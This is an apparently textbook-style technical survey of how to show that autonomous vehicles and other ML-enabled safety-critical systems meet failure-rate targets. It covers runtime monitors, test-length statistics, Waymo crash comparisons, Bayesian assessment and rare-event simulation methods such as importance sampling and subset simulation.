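Monitors that check outputs can be simple too. A rule such as "never command more than this speed on this curve" fits in a few lines of code, and engineers may be able to prove that the code is correct. This is valuable because, as Littlewood and Rushby showed, the chance that the main component fails *and* the monitor is faulty is the product of the two probabilities. This holds without assuming that their failures are independent, because whether the monitor contains a fault is fixed and doesn't depend on the next input. If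 the component fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that the monitor has any fault, the probability of an undetected failure on a given demand is at most $10^{-5}$.

The argument covers only failures that a perfect monitor would catch. A flawless speed check won't detect that the camera has missed a pedestrian. Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024), in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, address this for an autonomous train by analysing the steering system mathematically and checking the perception system's results while the train runs. They then connect the real network and the real checker to a simulation of the mathematical model, so that weaknesses in either show up as unsafe behaviour of the train.

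There is no simple, verifiable rule for detecting unfamiliar inputs. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that learns from examples instead. It records the values inside the network as the network processes known images, groups similar cases and draws a box around each group. The monitor accepts a new decision if its values fall inside a box of correct decisions and rejects it if they fall inside a box of mistakes. Values outside every box suggest that the image is unlike anything the developers collected.

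Such a monitor can be wrong, so its failure probability also needs evidence. The known cases in each box can be used to estimate how often the monitor will be wrong there, provided that future images come from the same distribution. A monitor that uses the network's internal values also shares an obvious cause of failure with the network. If the network represents a child in a costume as a bush, the internal values may match those for an ordinary bush, and the monitor may miss the error.

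### The cost of testing a monitor

Take a component that fails on one demand in 1,000 and a monitor that catches 99% of its failures. Together they fail on

$$10^{-3}\times0.01=10^{-5}$$

of demands, if the safe response always works. Improving the component itself a hundredfold might be impossible, so this looks like a bargain. But someone has to show that the monitor really catches 99%.

If a monitor catches at most 99% of a component's failures, the chance that it catches $n$ in a row is at most $0.99^n$, which falls below 5% at $n=299$. Catching 299 representative failures without a miss therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the monitor catches more than 99% of failures. If the component fails once per 1,000 demands, collecting 299 failures takes about 299,000 demands. Testing the monitor separately reduces the number of demands very little, because testing the component and monitor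 together to show a failure probability below $10^{-5}$ per demand takes 299,572 demands without a failure.

The saving comes from finding failures faster. If a simulator produces them a hundred times as often as they occur in use, 299 failures take only about 3,000 runs, but the simulated failures must have the same mix of causes as those in use. Suppose glare causes 90% of a detector's failures and partly hidden pedestrians cause 10%, and the monitor catches 99.9% of the glare failures but only half of the others. In use it catches 94.9% of all failures, and the system's failure probability is $5\times10^{-5}$, five times the target. If the simulator produced only glare failures, the monitor would still have a 74% chance of passing the test.

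When the mix of failures in a test differs from the mix in use, testers can correct for the difference if they know how common each kind of failure is in use. They measure the share of each kind that the monitor catches, then weight the results by how common each kind is. Failures left over from development are a poor sample because the developers have usually retrained the network to fix them, and may have used them to build the monitor.

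### False alarms and the risk of the fallback

A monitor can catch every failure by rejecting every input. Bensalem and colleagues describe such a system as safe, though its performance is bad. That is true only if the fallback is safe. Let $p$ be the component's failure probability, $c$ the share of failures that the monitor catches, $f$ the share of good decisions that it wrongly rejects, and $r$ the chance that the fallback itself ends dangerously. The system's failure probability is

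$$P=p(1-c)+\bigl[pc+(1-p)f\bigr]r.$$

The first term is for failures that the monitor misses, and the second is for everything that goes wrong after an alarm. Suppose $p$ and $r$ are both one in 1,000, the latter perhaps because another car sometimes hits a vehicle that brakes suddenly. The table compares three settings of the same monitor, with invented catch and false-alarm rates:

| Failures caught | Good decisions rejected | Danger from missed failures | Danger from the fallback | Total |
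|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | $1.0\times10^{-4}$ | $0.02\times10^{-4}$ | $1.0\times10^{-4}$ |
| 99% | 1% | $0.1\times10^{-4}$ | $0.11\times10^{-4}$ | $0.21\times10^{-4}$ |
| 99.9% | 10% | $0.01\times10^{-4}$ | $1.0\times10^{-4}$ | $1.0\times10^{-4}$ |

The middle setting is best, but its failure probability is still twice the $10^{-5}$ that the simple multiplication gave. The strictest setting is no better than the most lenient, because it uses a risky fallback on one demand in ten. Even at the middle setting, about nine in ten alarms are false, because good decisions are much more common than failures. A human driver who has to take over each time may soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

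The effect of a false alarm also depends on what the system does next. When SMIRK's monitor rejects an image as unfamiliar, the car doesn't brake. This prevents some ghost braking, but if the image shows a real pedestrian, the monitor has turned a correct detection into a miss.

Stopping is a fairly safe response for a freight train, much riskier for a car on a motorway, and impossible for an aircraft in flight. In Mobileye's design, the car can instead continue on one subsystem if the other fails. Driving for ten more minutes on a subsystem that fails once in 30,000 hours adds a risk of only about six in a million, unless the cause of the first failure also affects the second subsystem.

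Assessors should therefore measure $r$ in the situations that set off the monitor. If heavy rain causes most of the alarms and sudden braking is ten times as dangerous on wet roads, the total in the middle row rises from $2.1\times10^{-5}$ to $1.2\times10^{-4}$, and the most lenient setting may become the safest of the three.

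## How much testing shows that a target is met

The most direct way to show that a system meets its target is to run it for a long time in realistic conditions and count the failures. The calculation is simplest when the test produces no failures.

### Tests without a failure

A system that fails independently with probability $p$ on each demand survives $n$ demands with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-np}$ when $p$ is small. Testers want a system that misses its target to have only a small chance $\alpha$ of passing. If $p$ is the target, they need $e^{-np}\le\alpha$, or

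$$n\ge\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{p}.$$

For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $\ln 20$ is 2.996, so the test has to last about $3/p$. For 99% confidence it has to last $4.6/p$. The formula also works for failures per hour, with $n$ in hours:

| Target per hour | Failure-free hours (95% confidence) | One system running non-stop | 1,000 vehicles, ten hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | 34 years | 30 days |
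| $10^{-7}$ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 8 years |
| $10^{-9}$ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 820 years |

The middle row matches the EU's example for driverless vehicles, which counts deaths. The last row is the limit for a catastrophic failure condition on an airliner.

A system that only just meets its target has a 5% chance of passing such a test. A system that fails half as often has a 22% chance, and one that fails a tenth as often has a 74% chance. A company whose system is good but not outstanding should therefore plan a longer test that allows for some failures.

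### What a failure adds

If failures occur independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is $m$, the chance of at most one failure is $e^{-m}(1+m)$, which falls to 5% at $m=4.74$. One failure therefore lengthens the test from $3/p$ to $4.74/p$. For a target of $10^{-7}$ per hour, this adds 17 million hours, or almost five years for the 1,000 vehicles.

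| Failures allowed | Test length for $10^{-7}$ per hour | Chance that a system twice as good as the target passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million hours | 22% |
| 1 | 47 million hours | 31% |
| 2 | 63 million hours | 39% |
| 5 | 105 million hours | 57% |
| 10 | 170 million hours | 77% |

Testers have to choose a row before they start. If they plan for no failures but extend the test to 47 million hours after one occurs, a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

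In practice, developers fix the cause of a failure, so strictly the test count starts again from zero unless someone can justify reusing the earlier evidence.

### Targets beyond the reach of testing

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the example of an aircraft system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed $10^{-9}$. This limit is $10^{-10}$ per hour, ten times stricter than the last row of the first table. A system that just met it would run for 1.1 million years on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at the same time would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

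They also considered whether the history of debugging could replace some of this testing. A reliability growth model extrapolates from how the failure rate falls as developers remove bugs. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its developers had removed one bug, and on 0.08% after they had removed six. If that trend continued, the developers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. For five other programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the trend continues far beyond the data, and nobody could check that assumption.

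Systems that rarely have to act need much less testing time. Butler and Finelli calculated that if testing an input took a tenth of a second, a system with ten inputs a second would need 1.1 million years of testing to produce one failure. A system with the same target but one input a day would need 1.3 years, because each tenth of a second of testing would represent a day of use. But flight-control computers and car camera systems have many inputs a second.

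Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which treats the unknown failure rate as having a probability distribution. The prior distribution expresses what someone believes before the test, and the results turn it into a posterior distribution. For an observer who starts out considering all failure rates equally likely, the chance that a system survives another $t$ hours after $t_0$ hours without failure is

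$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 and a 0.1% chance of another million.

A more optimistic prior gives more confidence after the same test, but most of that confidence comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini looked for priors that would give a system a 50% chance of surviving a million more hours after a 1,000-hour test. Even before the test, one such prior gave the system a 46% chance of surviving a million hours.

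A good record with earlier products doesn't help much either. If all $n$ products built with a development method have met their targets, and the observer began with no opinion about the method, the chance that the next one does too is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, the next product still has a one-in-twelve chance of missing its target.

A target of $10^{-9}$ per hour still seems reasonable for one system among many. Littlewood and Strigini point out that it corresponds to about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft may well meet the target, but its designers cannot find out by testing before it enters service.

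Other engineers later cited the paper as showing that no one can demonstrate a failure probability below $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$ per demand. Littlewood and Strigini rejected that reading in a 2011 follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can afford, and faster computers have made far more simulated testing affordable. More of the doubt then concerns the test equipment and the oracle, the procedure that decides whether each result was correct. If there is a 2% chance that the oracle cannot recognise a dangerous failure, an unsafe system has at least a 2% chance of passing, however many runs the testers add.

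### Counting miles

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied these statistics to driverless cars. Their report for the research organisation RAND used the rates for American human drivers in 2013 as benchmarks. All the distances in the table are for 95% confidence:

| What the test has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
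|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the benchmark, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The true rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the benchmark | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes that the car really is 20% better and gives the test an 80% chance of showing it. For deaths, a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years for the first row, 400 for the second and about 500 for the third. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show their cars were safe through test driving alone before putting them on sale.

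The test distance needed depends heavily on how much safer the car is than human drivers. At most two deaths in 580 million miles would show that the car is safer, and a car that caused 80% fewer deaths than human drivers would have an 87% chance of passing that test. If it caused only 20% fewer deaths, showing that it was safer would take about twenty times as many miles.

### What driverless fleets have shown

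Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has since driven much further than Kalra and Paddock's imaginary fleet. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025. The total reached 271 million by the end of June 2026, according to company figures in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). At that pace, about 200 million miles a year, Kalra and Paddock's 11 billion miles would still take more than 50 years.

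*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two peer-reviewed comparisons of Waymo's vehicles with human drivers, both by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. After 7.1 million miles, the rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80% lower than the human benchmark, and the rate of police-reported crashes was 55% lower. After 56.7 million miles, the researchers had enough data to divide crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction relative to human drivers was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

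In its latest figures, which cover all 271 million miles, Waymo reports 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82% (quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026)). That implies about 185 crashes, compared with the 1,026 expected from the human benchmark. If the benchmark is right, chance variation in a count of 185 puts the reduction between about 79% and 84%.

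The benchmark is a larger source of doubt. It implies that human drivers have 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. The independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared about 50 million Waymo miles with human driving in the same areas. It found that human drivers had 4.06 crashes per million miles of the kind normally reported to the police, with or without injuries, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The two studies cover different periods and mixtures of roads, but Waymo's benchmark looks high for injury crashes alone. Even if the correct benchmark were half as high, Waymo would still have had 64% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

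IIHS found that Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate. This rate is based on about 64 crashes, so allowing for chance variation, the reduction could be between roughly 60% and 76%. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing* reports that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest generation of cars. The second figure is evidence against the objection, made by critics cited by Infobae, that comparing Waymo's modern cars with a human fleet that includes old vehicles may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking.

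The evidence for fewer crashes and fewer injuries is therefore strong, at least where Waymo operates. The data probably support a reduction in serious injuries too. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, but such a large reduction leaves few crashes to count. If the benchmark predicted 60 of these crashes (an illustrative figure) and three occurred, the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

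The evidence on deaths is not yet as strong. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance is slightly too short to show with 95% confidence that Waymo is no worse than average, and a single death would raise the required distance to 435 million miles. If Waymo causes 80% fewer deaths, it could complete the 580-million-mile test around the start of 2028.

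The fleet's mileage is further from being enough to show that it meets the EU's example target of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour. At an assumed average of 25 miles per hour, 271 million miles is about 11 million hours of driving, roughly a third of the 30 million failure-free hours required.

All of this evidence came from cars that were already carrying passengers, so it doesn't settle whether to allow a new vehicle onto the road. It also spans many software versions and covers only one company. Other operators don't have to publish how far their cars drive without a human, so outsiders usually can't calculate their crash rates.

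### Using what is already known

Before a road test begins, developers usually have other evidence, such as design analyses, simulations and experience with similar vehicles. Ignoring this evidence makes the test longer than necessary. Bayesian statistics can include it, but usually requires a complete prior distribution, which gives the probability of every possible failure rate. Few assessors could justify a distribution in that much detail, and its far end, where nobody has data, can determine the result.

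In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues considered an expert who makes only one claim about a system. Strigini, Povyakalo, Zhao and colleagues extended this kind of reasoning to the road testing of driverless cars, under the name conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states a few beliefs that the evidence can justify, then uses the prior that gives the least confidence in the system among all those consistent with these beliefs.

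Suppose the target is $p$ failures per hour, and the developers designed the vehicle to a stricter goal, $\varepsilon$. The only stated belief is that the vehicle meets the goal with probability $\theta$. To find the worst prior for a test without failures, imagine trying to make the test as unhelpful as possible. Among vehicles that meet the goal, those exactly at $\varepsilon$ are the least likely to survive the test. Among those that miss the target, the ones barely above $p$ are the most likely to survive. The worst prior therefore puts probability $\theta$ on $\varepsilon$ and the remaining $1-\theta$ just above $p$. After $n$ hours without failure, the confidence that the vehicle meets its target is

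$$C=\frac{\theta e^{-n\varepsilon}}{\theta e^{-n\varepsilon}+(1-\theta)e^{-np}}.$$

Solving for $n$ gives

$$n=\frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\left[\ln\frac{C}{1-C}-\ln\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\right].$$

Take a target of $10^{-7}$ per hour, a goal of $10^{-8}$ and a prior confidence of 90% that the vehicle meets the goal. For a final confidence of 95%,

$$n=\frac{\ln 19-\ln 9}{9\times10^{-8}}\approx 8.3\text{ million hours}.$$

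The standard test takes 30 million. The 1,000 vehicles would finish in a little over two years instead of eight.

| Prior confidence in the goal | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence in the target |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33 million |
| 75% | 21 million |
| 90% | 8.3 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The last row shows that an assessor who is 95% confident at the start needs no test, because 95% is the confidence required. The method can therefore mislead if $\theta$ is inflated, although it protects against bad assumptions about the rest of the distribution. If the evidence had justified a prior confidence of only 50% instead of 90%, the 8.3 million hours would have raised it to 68%, not 95%. The prior evidence must also be separate from the road test, or the same miles will count twice.

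The result also depends on the gap between the goal and the target. If the only prior belief is about the target itself, $\varepsilon$ equals $p$, and the confidence stays at $\theta$ however long the test lasts. This is because the worst prior then puts its weight on failure probabilities just below and just above the target, which no test can tell apart.

If a failure occurs, the assessor also has to state the lowest failure rate that is physically possible, say $10^{-10}$ per hour because of hardware faults. Under the worst prior, all the good vehicles have this rate, which would make a failure very surprising, so a single failure in the 8.3 million hours leaves a confidence of 2%. Getting back to 95% would take a total of 77 million hours without another failure. The standard test with one failure takes 47 million, so the prior belief that saved 22 million hours when there were no failures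 now adds 30 million.

*Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (Popov, 2025) shows the same sensitivity in an invented example, where two accidents in 500 miles cut the confidence from 41% to about 0.003%. An assessor can reduce the effect by stating further beliefs, such as that a nearly perfect vehicle is unlikely, but each belief needs its own justification.

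### One rate for different conditions

Popov's main criticism is that any method that uses a single failure rate per mile treats a mile on an empty motorway in sunshine the same as a mile through a crowded city in snow.

How much this matters is easy to calculate for a test without failures. Let $w_i$ be the share of future use that takes place in condition $i$, and $n_i$ the number of test hours in that condition. The highest overall failure rate that is consistent with the test at 95% confidence is then

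$$3\times\max_i\frac{w_i}{n_i}.$$

If the test has the same mix of conditions as future use, this reduces to the familiar $3/n$. But suppose only 1% of 30 million test hours were in heavy rain, and rain will make up 10% of use. The bound is

$$3\times\frac{0.1}{300{,}000}=10^{-6}\text{ per hour},$$

ten times the target that the test seemed to establish.

Popov instead estimates a separate accident probability for each condition and combines them according to how often each condition occurs. Accidents and miles in rain change only the estimate for rain. How often each condition occurs is also uncertain, so Popov gives these frequencies a probability distribution and updates it with the number of miles driven in each condition.

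In his example, five cars drive 500 miles in total without an accident. The probabilities are far higher than for real cars, to keep the numbers simple:

| Condition | Expected share of miles before | After | Accident probability per mile before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 22.8% | 0.0066 | 0.0047 |
| 2 | 10% | 22.2% | 0.0025 | 0.0022 |
| 3 | 40% | 24.8% | 0.0013 | 0.0012 |
| 4 | 30% | 17.7% | 0.0020 | 0.0019 |
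| 5 | 10% | 12.5% | 0.0025 | 0.0021 |

The estimated accident probability falls in every condition, yet the average rises from 0.0023 to 0.0025 per mile. The cars drove much more than expected in condition 1, the most dangerous, so the model now predicts a larger share of future driving in that condition.

Popov compares the confidence each method gives that the accident probability is at most 0.002 per mile. Before the drive, the confidence is 41%. A standard Bayesian calculation with a single rate raises it to 56%, whereas the calculation by condition lowers it to 36%. Popov gives 54% for conservative Bayesian inference, but the worst prior consistent with the stated belief would leave it at 41%. Even 41% is higher than 36%, which still supports Popov's point that a method can make conservative assumptions about the failure rate and optimistic ones about the conditions.

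A weakness of the example is that test drivers often seek out difficult conditions, so their routes are weak evidence of where customers will drive. If the shares had stayed at their original values, the average accident probability would have fallen to 0.0020. An assessor would do better to keep Popov's separate estimates but take the shares from a survey of expected use.

Treating the conditions as unrelated may also be too pessimistic. Popov assumes that experience in one condition provides no evidence about the others, but he acknowledges that a single fault could cause accidents in several. A single-rate model assumes the opposite, that every mile is equally informative about all conditions. The truth is probably between these two assumptions, but there is no established way to measure where.

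The IIHS results show that Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers differs between conditions. It was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 71% below it in Los Angeles, but only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% above, although the sample there was small.

Many developers now test vehicles in a catalogue of traffic scenarios instead of just accumulating miles. Popov objects that such testing often ignores statistical confidence, so nobody can translate a pass into an expected number of accidents. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) also argue for basing scenario tests on statistics in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*.

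Separate records for each condition can also save money. When a company moves into a new city, it can reweight its existing results and run new tests only in conditions where it has little data. In the rain example, another 2.7 million failure-free hours in heavy rain would bring the bound down to $10^{-7}$ per hour, whereas 30 million more hours with the original mix of conditions would only halve it.

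## Simulating rare failures efficiently

A simulator can put a car through more emergencies in a day than a test fleet meets in years, and nobody gets hurt. The simplest way to use one is Monte Carlo simulation, which means drawing inputs at random from the operational profile, running the system on each and counting the failures. If the true failure probability is $p$, the estimate from $N$ independent runs has a relative standard error of

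$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad N=\frac{1-p}{p\,\varepsilon^2},$$

as Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha explain in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019). For $p=10^{-6}$ and an error of 10%, $N$ is about 100 million. The testers need about 100 failures, and each one takes a million runs on average. At a minute per run, a single processor would need 190 years.

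If a system completes 3 million test runs without failing, developers can conclude with 95% confidence that $p$ is below $10^{-6}$, but they learn nothing about how the system fails. They need to see failures to compare two designs or find out what to fix.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws dangerous inputs more often than they occur in use and then corrects for having done so. Let $\pi(x)$ be the density of the operational profile and $q(x)$ the density that the testers actually draw from. Each failure counts in proportion to the ratio of the two:

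$$\hat P_f=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F(x_i)\,\frac{\pi(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

If an input is 50 times as common in the simulation as on the road, a failure on it counts as a fiftieth of a failure.

Suppose a system has one input, which follows a standard normal distribution, and fails whenever the input exceeds 4.75. Its failure probability is $1.02\times10^{-6}$. If the testers shift the mean of the sampling distribution from 0 to 4.75, half of all runs fail. The weight of a failure at $x$ is

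$$e^{11.28-4.75x},$$

which is $1.3\times10^{-5}$ at 4.75 and about 35 times smaller at 5.5. The estimate reaches a relative error of 10% after about 540 runs instead of 100 million.

The number of runs needed depends heavily on the choice of $q$. If the testers shift the mean to 7, nearly every run fails, but they need about 6,400 runs because most of the true failure probability comes from inputs just above 4.75, and the few runs that land there now have very large weights.

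Extra inputs make the problem worse. Suppose the system has another 100 normally distributed inputs that don't affect safety, and the sampling distribution mistakenly shifts each of them by 0.3 standard deviations. The weights then vary so much that the number of runs needed rises from 540 to about 5 million.

### Failures in a place nobody sampled

Suppose that the system also fails when its input is below −4.75. The true failure probability doubles to $2.03\times10^{-6}$. A sampling distribution centred on 4.75 produces an input below −4.75 only about once in $10^{21}$ runs, so in practice the simulation never finds these failures. The estimate settles near $1.02\times10^{-6}$, half the true value, yet the calculated error after 540 runs is still 10%. Further runs reduce the calculated error but don't correct the estimate.

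Testers who know about both regions can draw half their inputs around each, and 540 runs are again enough. The hard part is knowing about both. A common precaution is to draw some inputs, say a tenth, from the unmodified profile, which prevents any weight from exceeding 10. But a tenth of 540 is only 54 runs, which together have about one chance in 18,000 of hitting the second region.

If testers assume nothing about where failures lie, they still need 3 million ordinary runs to rule out an undiscovered failure region whose probability is $10^{-6}$, for the same reason as in a failure-free road test. The reduction from 100 million runs to 540 therefore depends on the testers having found every region that matters.

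### Subset simulation

Subset simulation, also known as multilevel splitting, approaches the failure region in stages, so the testers don't need to know in advance where it is. It uses the limit-state function $g$, which falls to zero at failure, and a series of levels $L_1>L_2>\dots>L_{K-1}>0$:

$$P_f=P(g\le L_1)\;P(g\le L_2\mid g\le L_1)\cdots P(g\le 0\mid g\le L_{K-1}).$$

Six factors of one in ten make one in a million. In the example with a single failure region, they correspond to inputs above 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and finally 4.75. The procedure is as follows:

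1. Draw 1,000 inputs from the operational profile, run the system on each and sort the runs by $g$.
2. Set the first level so that the worst 100 runs lie beyond it, and discard the other 900.
3. Replace the discarded inputs with copies of the survivors, and change the copies slightly at random. Reject any change that leads back across the level. If a new input is less common in the profile than the old one, accept it only with a probability equal to the ratio of their densities.
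4. Set the next level at the worst 100 of the new runs, and continue until the level reaches zero.

The random changes in the third step are a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. After enough changes, the inputs have the same distribution as the profile's inputs beyond that level.

At about 1,000 runs per step, the procedure takes 6,000 runs. If all the inputs within a step were independent, each factor would have a relative variance of $0.9/(0.1\times1{,}000)=0.009$. The six variances add up to 0.054, which gives a relative error of 23%. Plain Monte Carlo would need 18.5 million runs to achieve the same error. Reducing the error to 10% with the stepwise procedure would take about 32,000 runs. In practice it takes more runs than these figures suggest, because copies of the same survivor resemble each other until they have been changed many times, and each change requires another run.

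Subset simulation's advantage over plain Monte Carlo grows as failures become rarer. When the failure probability drops from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-9}$, plain Monte Carlo needs 1,000 times as many runs. Subset simulation needs three more steps, and the number of runs for a 10% error rises from about 32,000 to 73,000.

Subset simulation would probably find both failure regions in the earlier example, because the first 1,000 inputs include large positive and large negative values. It works less well when $g$ gives no sign of approaching danger. Suppose a braking system usually stops with a comfortable gap, but its detector misses pedestrians completely when the sun is at one particular angle. The worst 100 early runs may all involve wet roads and late braking, so the search concentrates on wet roads. Norden and colleagues acknowledge that the kinds of failure the method discovers are limited by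 the number of samples and by how far the random changes can move the inputs. Including the detector's confidence score in $g$ might help if the score drops before the detector fails.

### Cross-entropy and learned samplers

Another approach is to improve the sampling distribution step by step. The ideal one would produce only failures, in the proportions in which they occur in use:

$$q^*(x)=\frac{F(x)\,\pi(x)}{P_f}.$$

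Every weight would then equal $P_f$, and a single run would give the exact answer. Unfortunately, writing down $q^*$ requires knowing $P_f$. The cross-entropy method looks for the closest match to it within a convenient family of distributions $q_\theta$, by choosing the settings $\theta$ that maximise

$$\sum_i F(x_i)\,w(x_i)\log q_\theta(x_i),$$

where $w(x_i)$ is the importance weight of each run.

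For a normal distribution with an adjustable mean, the new mean is the weighted average of the failing inputs. At first no run fails, so the method treats the worst tenth of runs as failures and repeats. In the example with one failure region, and with enough runs in each round, the mean moves from 0 to 1.75, then 3.32, 4.80 and finally 4.95. With two failure regions on opposite sides, the weighted average stays close to zero and the method makes little progress, so it needs a family of distributions with at least two peaks.

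Neural networks provide more flexible families of distributions. A normalizing flow turns normally distributed numbers into new inputs through a series of reversible steps. Because the steps are reversible, testers can calculate each input's exact density $q(x)$, which they need to compute its weight. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) combines several flows that push each other apart, a sensible design when failure regions are far from one another.

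### Experiments with driving software

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) applied adaptive importance sampling to whole driving systems and obtained 2 to 20 times as many rare events as plain Monte Carlo.

A year later, Norden and colleagues tested OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system from Comma AI that keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance. They ran it in a driving simulator, where it shared about a kilometre of motorway with five other cars for up to ten seconds, in varying weather. The limit-state function was based on the shortest time to collision during the run, and a run counted as a failure if that time was under 0.1 seconds.

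OpenPilot failed in about one run in 10,000, or once in 1,250 miles. Subset simulation reduced the variance of this estimate up to tenfold compared with plain Monte Carlo using the same number of runs, but plain Monte Carlo was more efficient for events more common than one in 1,000. A normalizing flow trained on the failures already found produced failures about 1,000 times as often as plain Monte Carlo and reduced the variance about a hundredfold, even counting the runs needed to train it.

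They checked the results against about 160,000 plain simulation runs. At one failure in 10,000, these runs contain only about 16 failures, so the check has a relative error of 25%. It would detect an estimate that was wrong by a factor of three, but not one that missed a tenth of the failures. The 1,250-mile figure is also for a simulated car without the radar and driver monitoring that most real users had.

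The failures were useful in themselves. In one crash, low sun blinded the camera, and the vision software correctly assigned high uncertainty to the position of the car ahead. The planning software handled that uncertainty poorly and accelerated into the car. Testing the two components separately would have missed this failure.

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replaced the hard levels of subset simulation with a gradually increasing penalty on safe runs. Their method also uses the slope of $g$ to move inputs towards failure, and normalizing flows to make successive stages easier to compare. They gave each method the same budget, between 50,000 and 100,000 runs, and repeated each experiment ten times. The table shows the typical relative error, calculated from their mean squared errors:

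| System | Failure probability | Plain Monte Carlo | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket landing, design 1 | $2.3\times10^{-5}$ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, design 2 | $2.4\times10^{-4}$ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Car climbing a hill | $1.6\times10^{-5}$ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Racing game, network 1 | $2.5\times10^{-5}$ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing game, network 2 | $9.5\times10^{-6}$ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

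To match neural bridge sampling, plain Monte Carlo would need about 108 times as many runs for the first rocket but fewer than three times as many for the hill-climbing car, a standard toy problem. In the car problem, the failure region is thin and irregular, and splitting did worse than plain sampling. The true values for the rockets and the car come from 50 million plain runs each. The researchers could do only 2 million runs of the racing game, where each takes up to a minute, so the game's two rows show only how much the estimates varied. The game also doesn't provide the slope of $g$, so they estimated it with a Gaussian process, a type of surrogate model.

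A mathematical proof of safety can be narrow. Other researchers had proved that the hill-climbing car's neural network always succeeds from a range of starting positions if the car starts at rest, but with a small random starting speed, it failed 16 times in a million. Average scores are also a poor basis for choosing between networks. In the racing game, the two networks had almost the same average score, 903 and 899, but the one with the higher average did disastrously about 2.6 times as often.

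### Traffic that is dangerous at the right moments

The largest reported savings come from Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, which appeared in *Nature* in 2023. In their simulated traffic, the other cars drive as people do in recorded data, except that at critical moments one of them may make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. A neural network decides how likely that move should be. The weight of a run is the product over all time steps,

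$$W=\prod_t\frac{P(u_t\mid s_t)}{q(u_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $s_t$ is the traffic situation and $u_t$ what the other cars do. If drivers cut in at one opportunity in 10,000 and the simulated car does so at one in ten (invented figures), each cut-in multiplies the weight by 0.001. At most time steps the traffic behaves naturally and the factor is 1, so the weights stay manageable even on long journeys.

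Such a network is hard to train because almost nothing that happens in traffic affects whether a crash occurs. Feng and colleagues therefore discarded the time steps at which the other cars' behaviour could hardly affect the outcome, which made up more than 99% of the total. The word "dense" in the method's name refers to this filtering.

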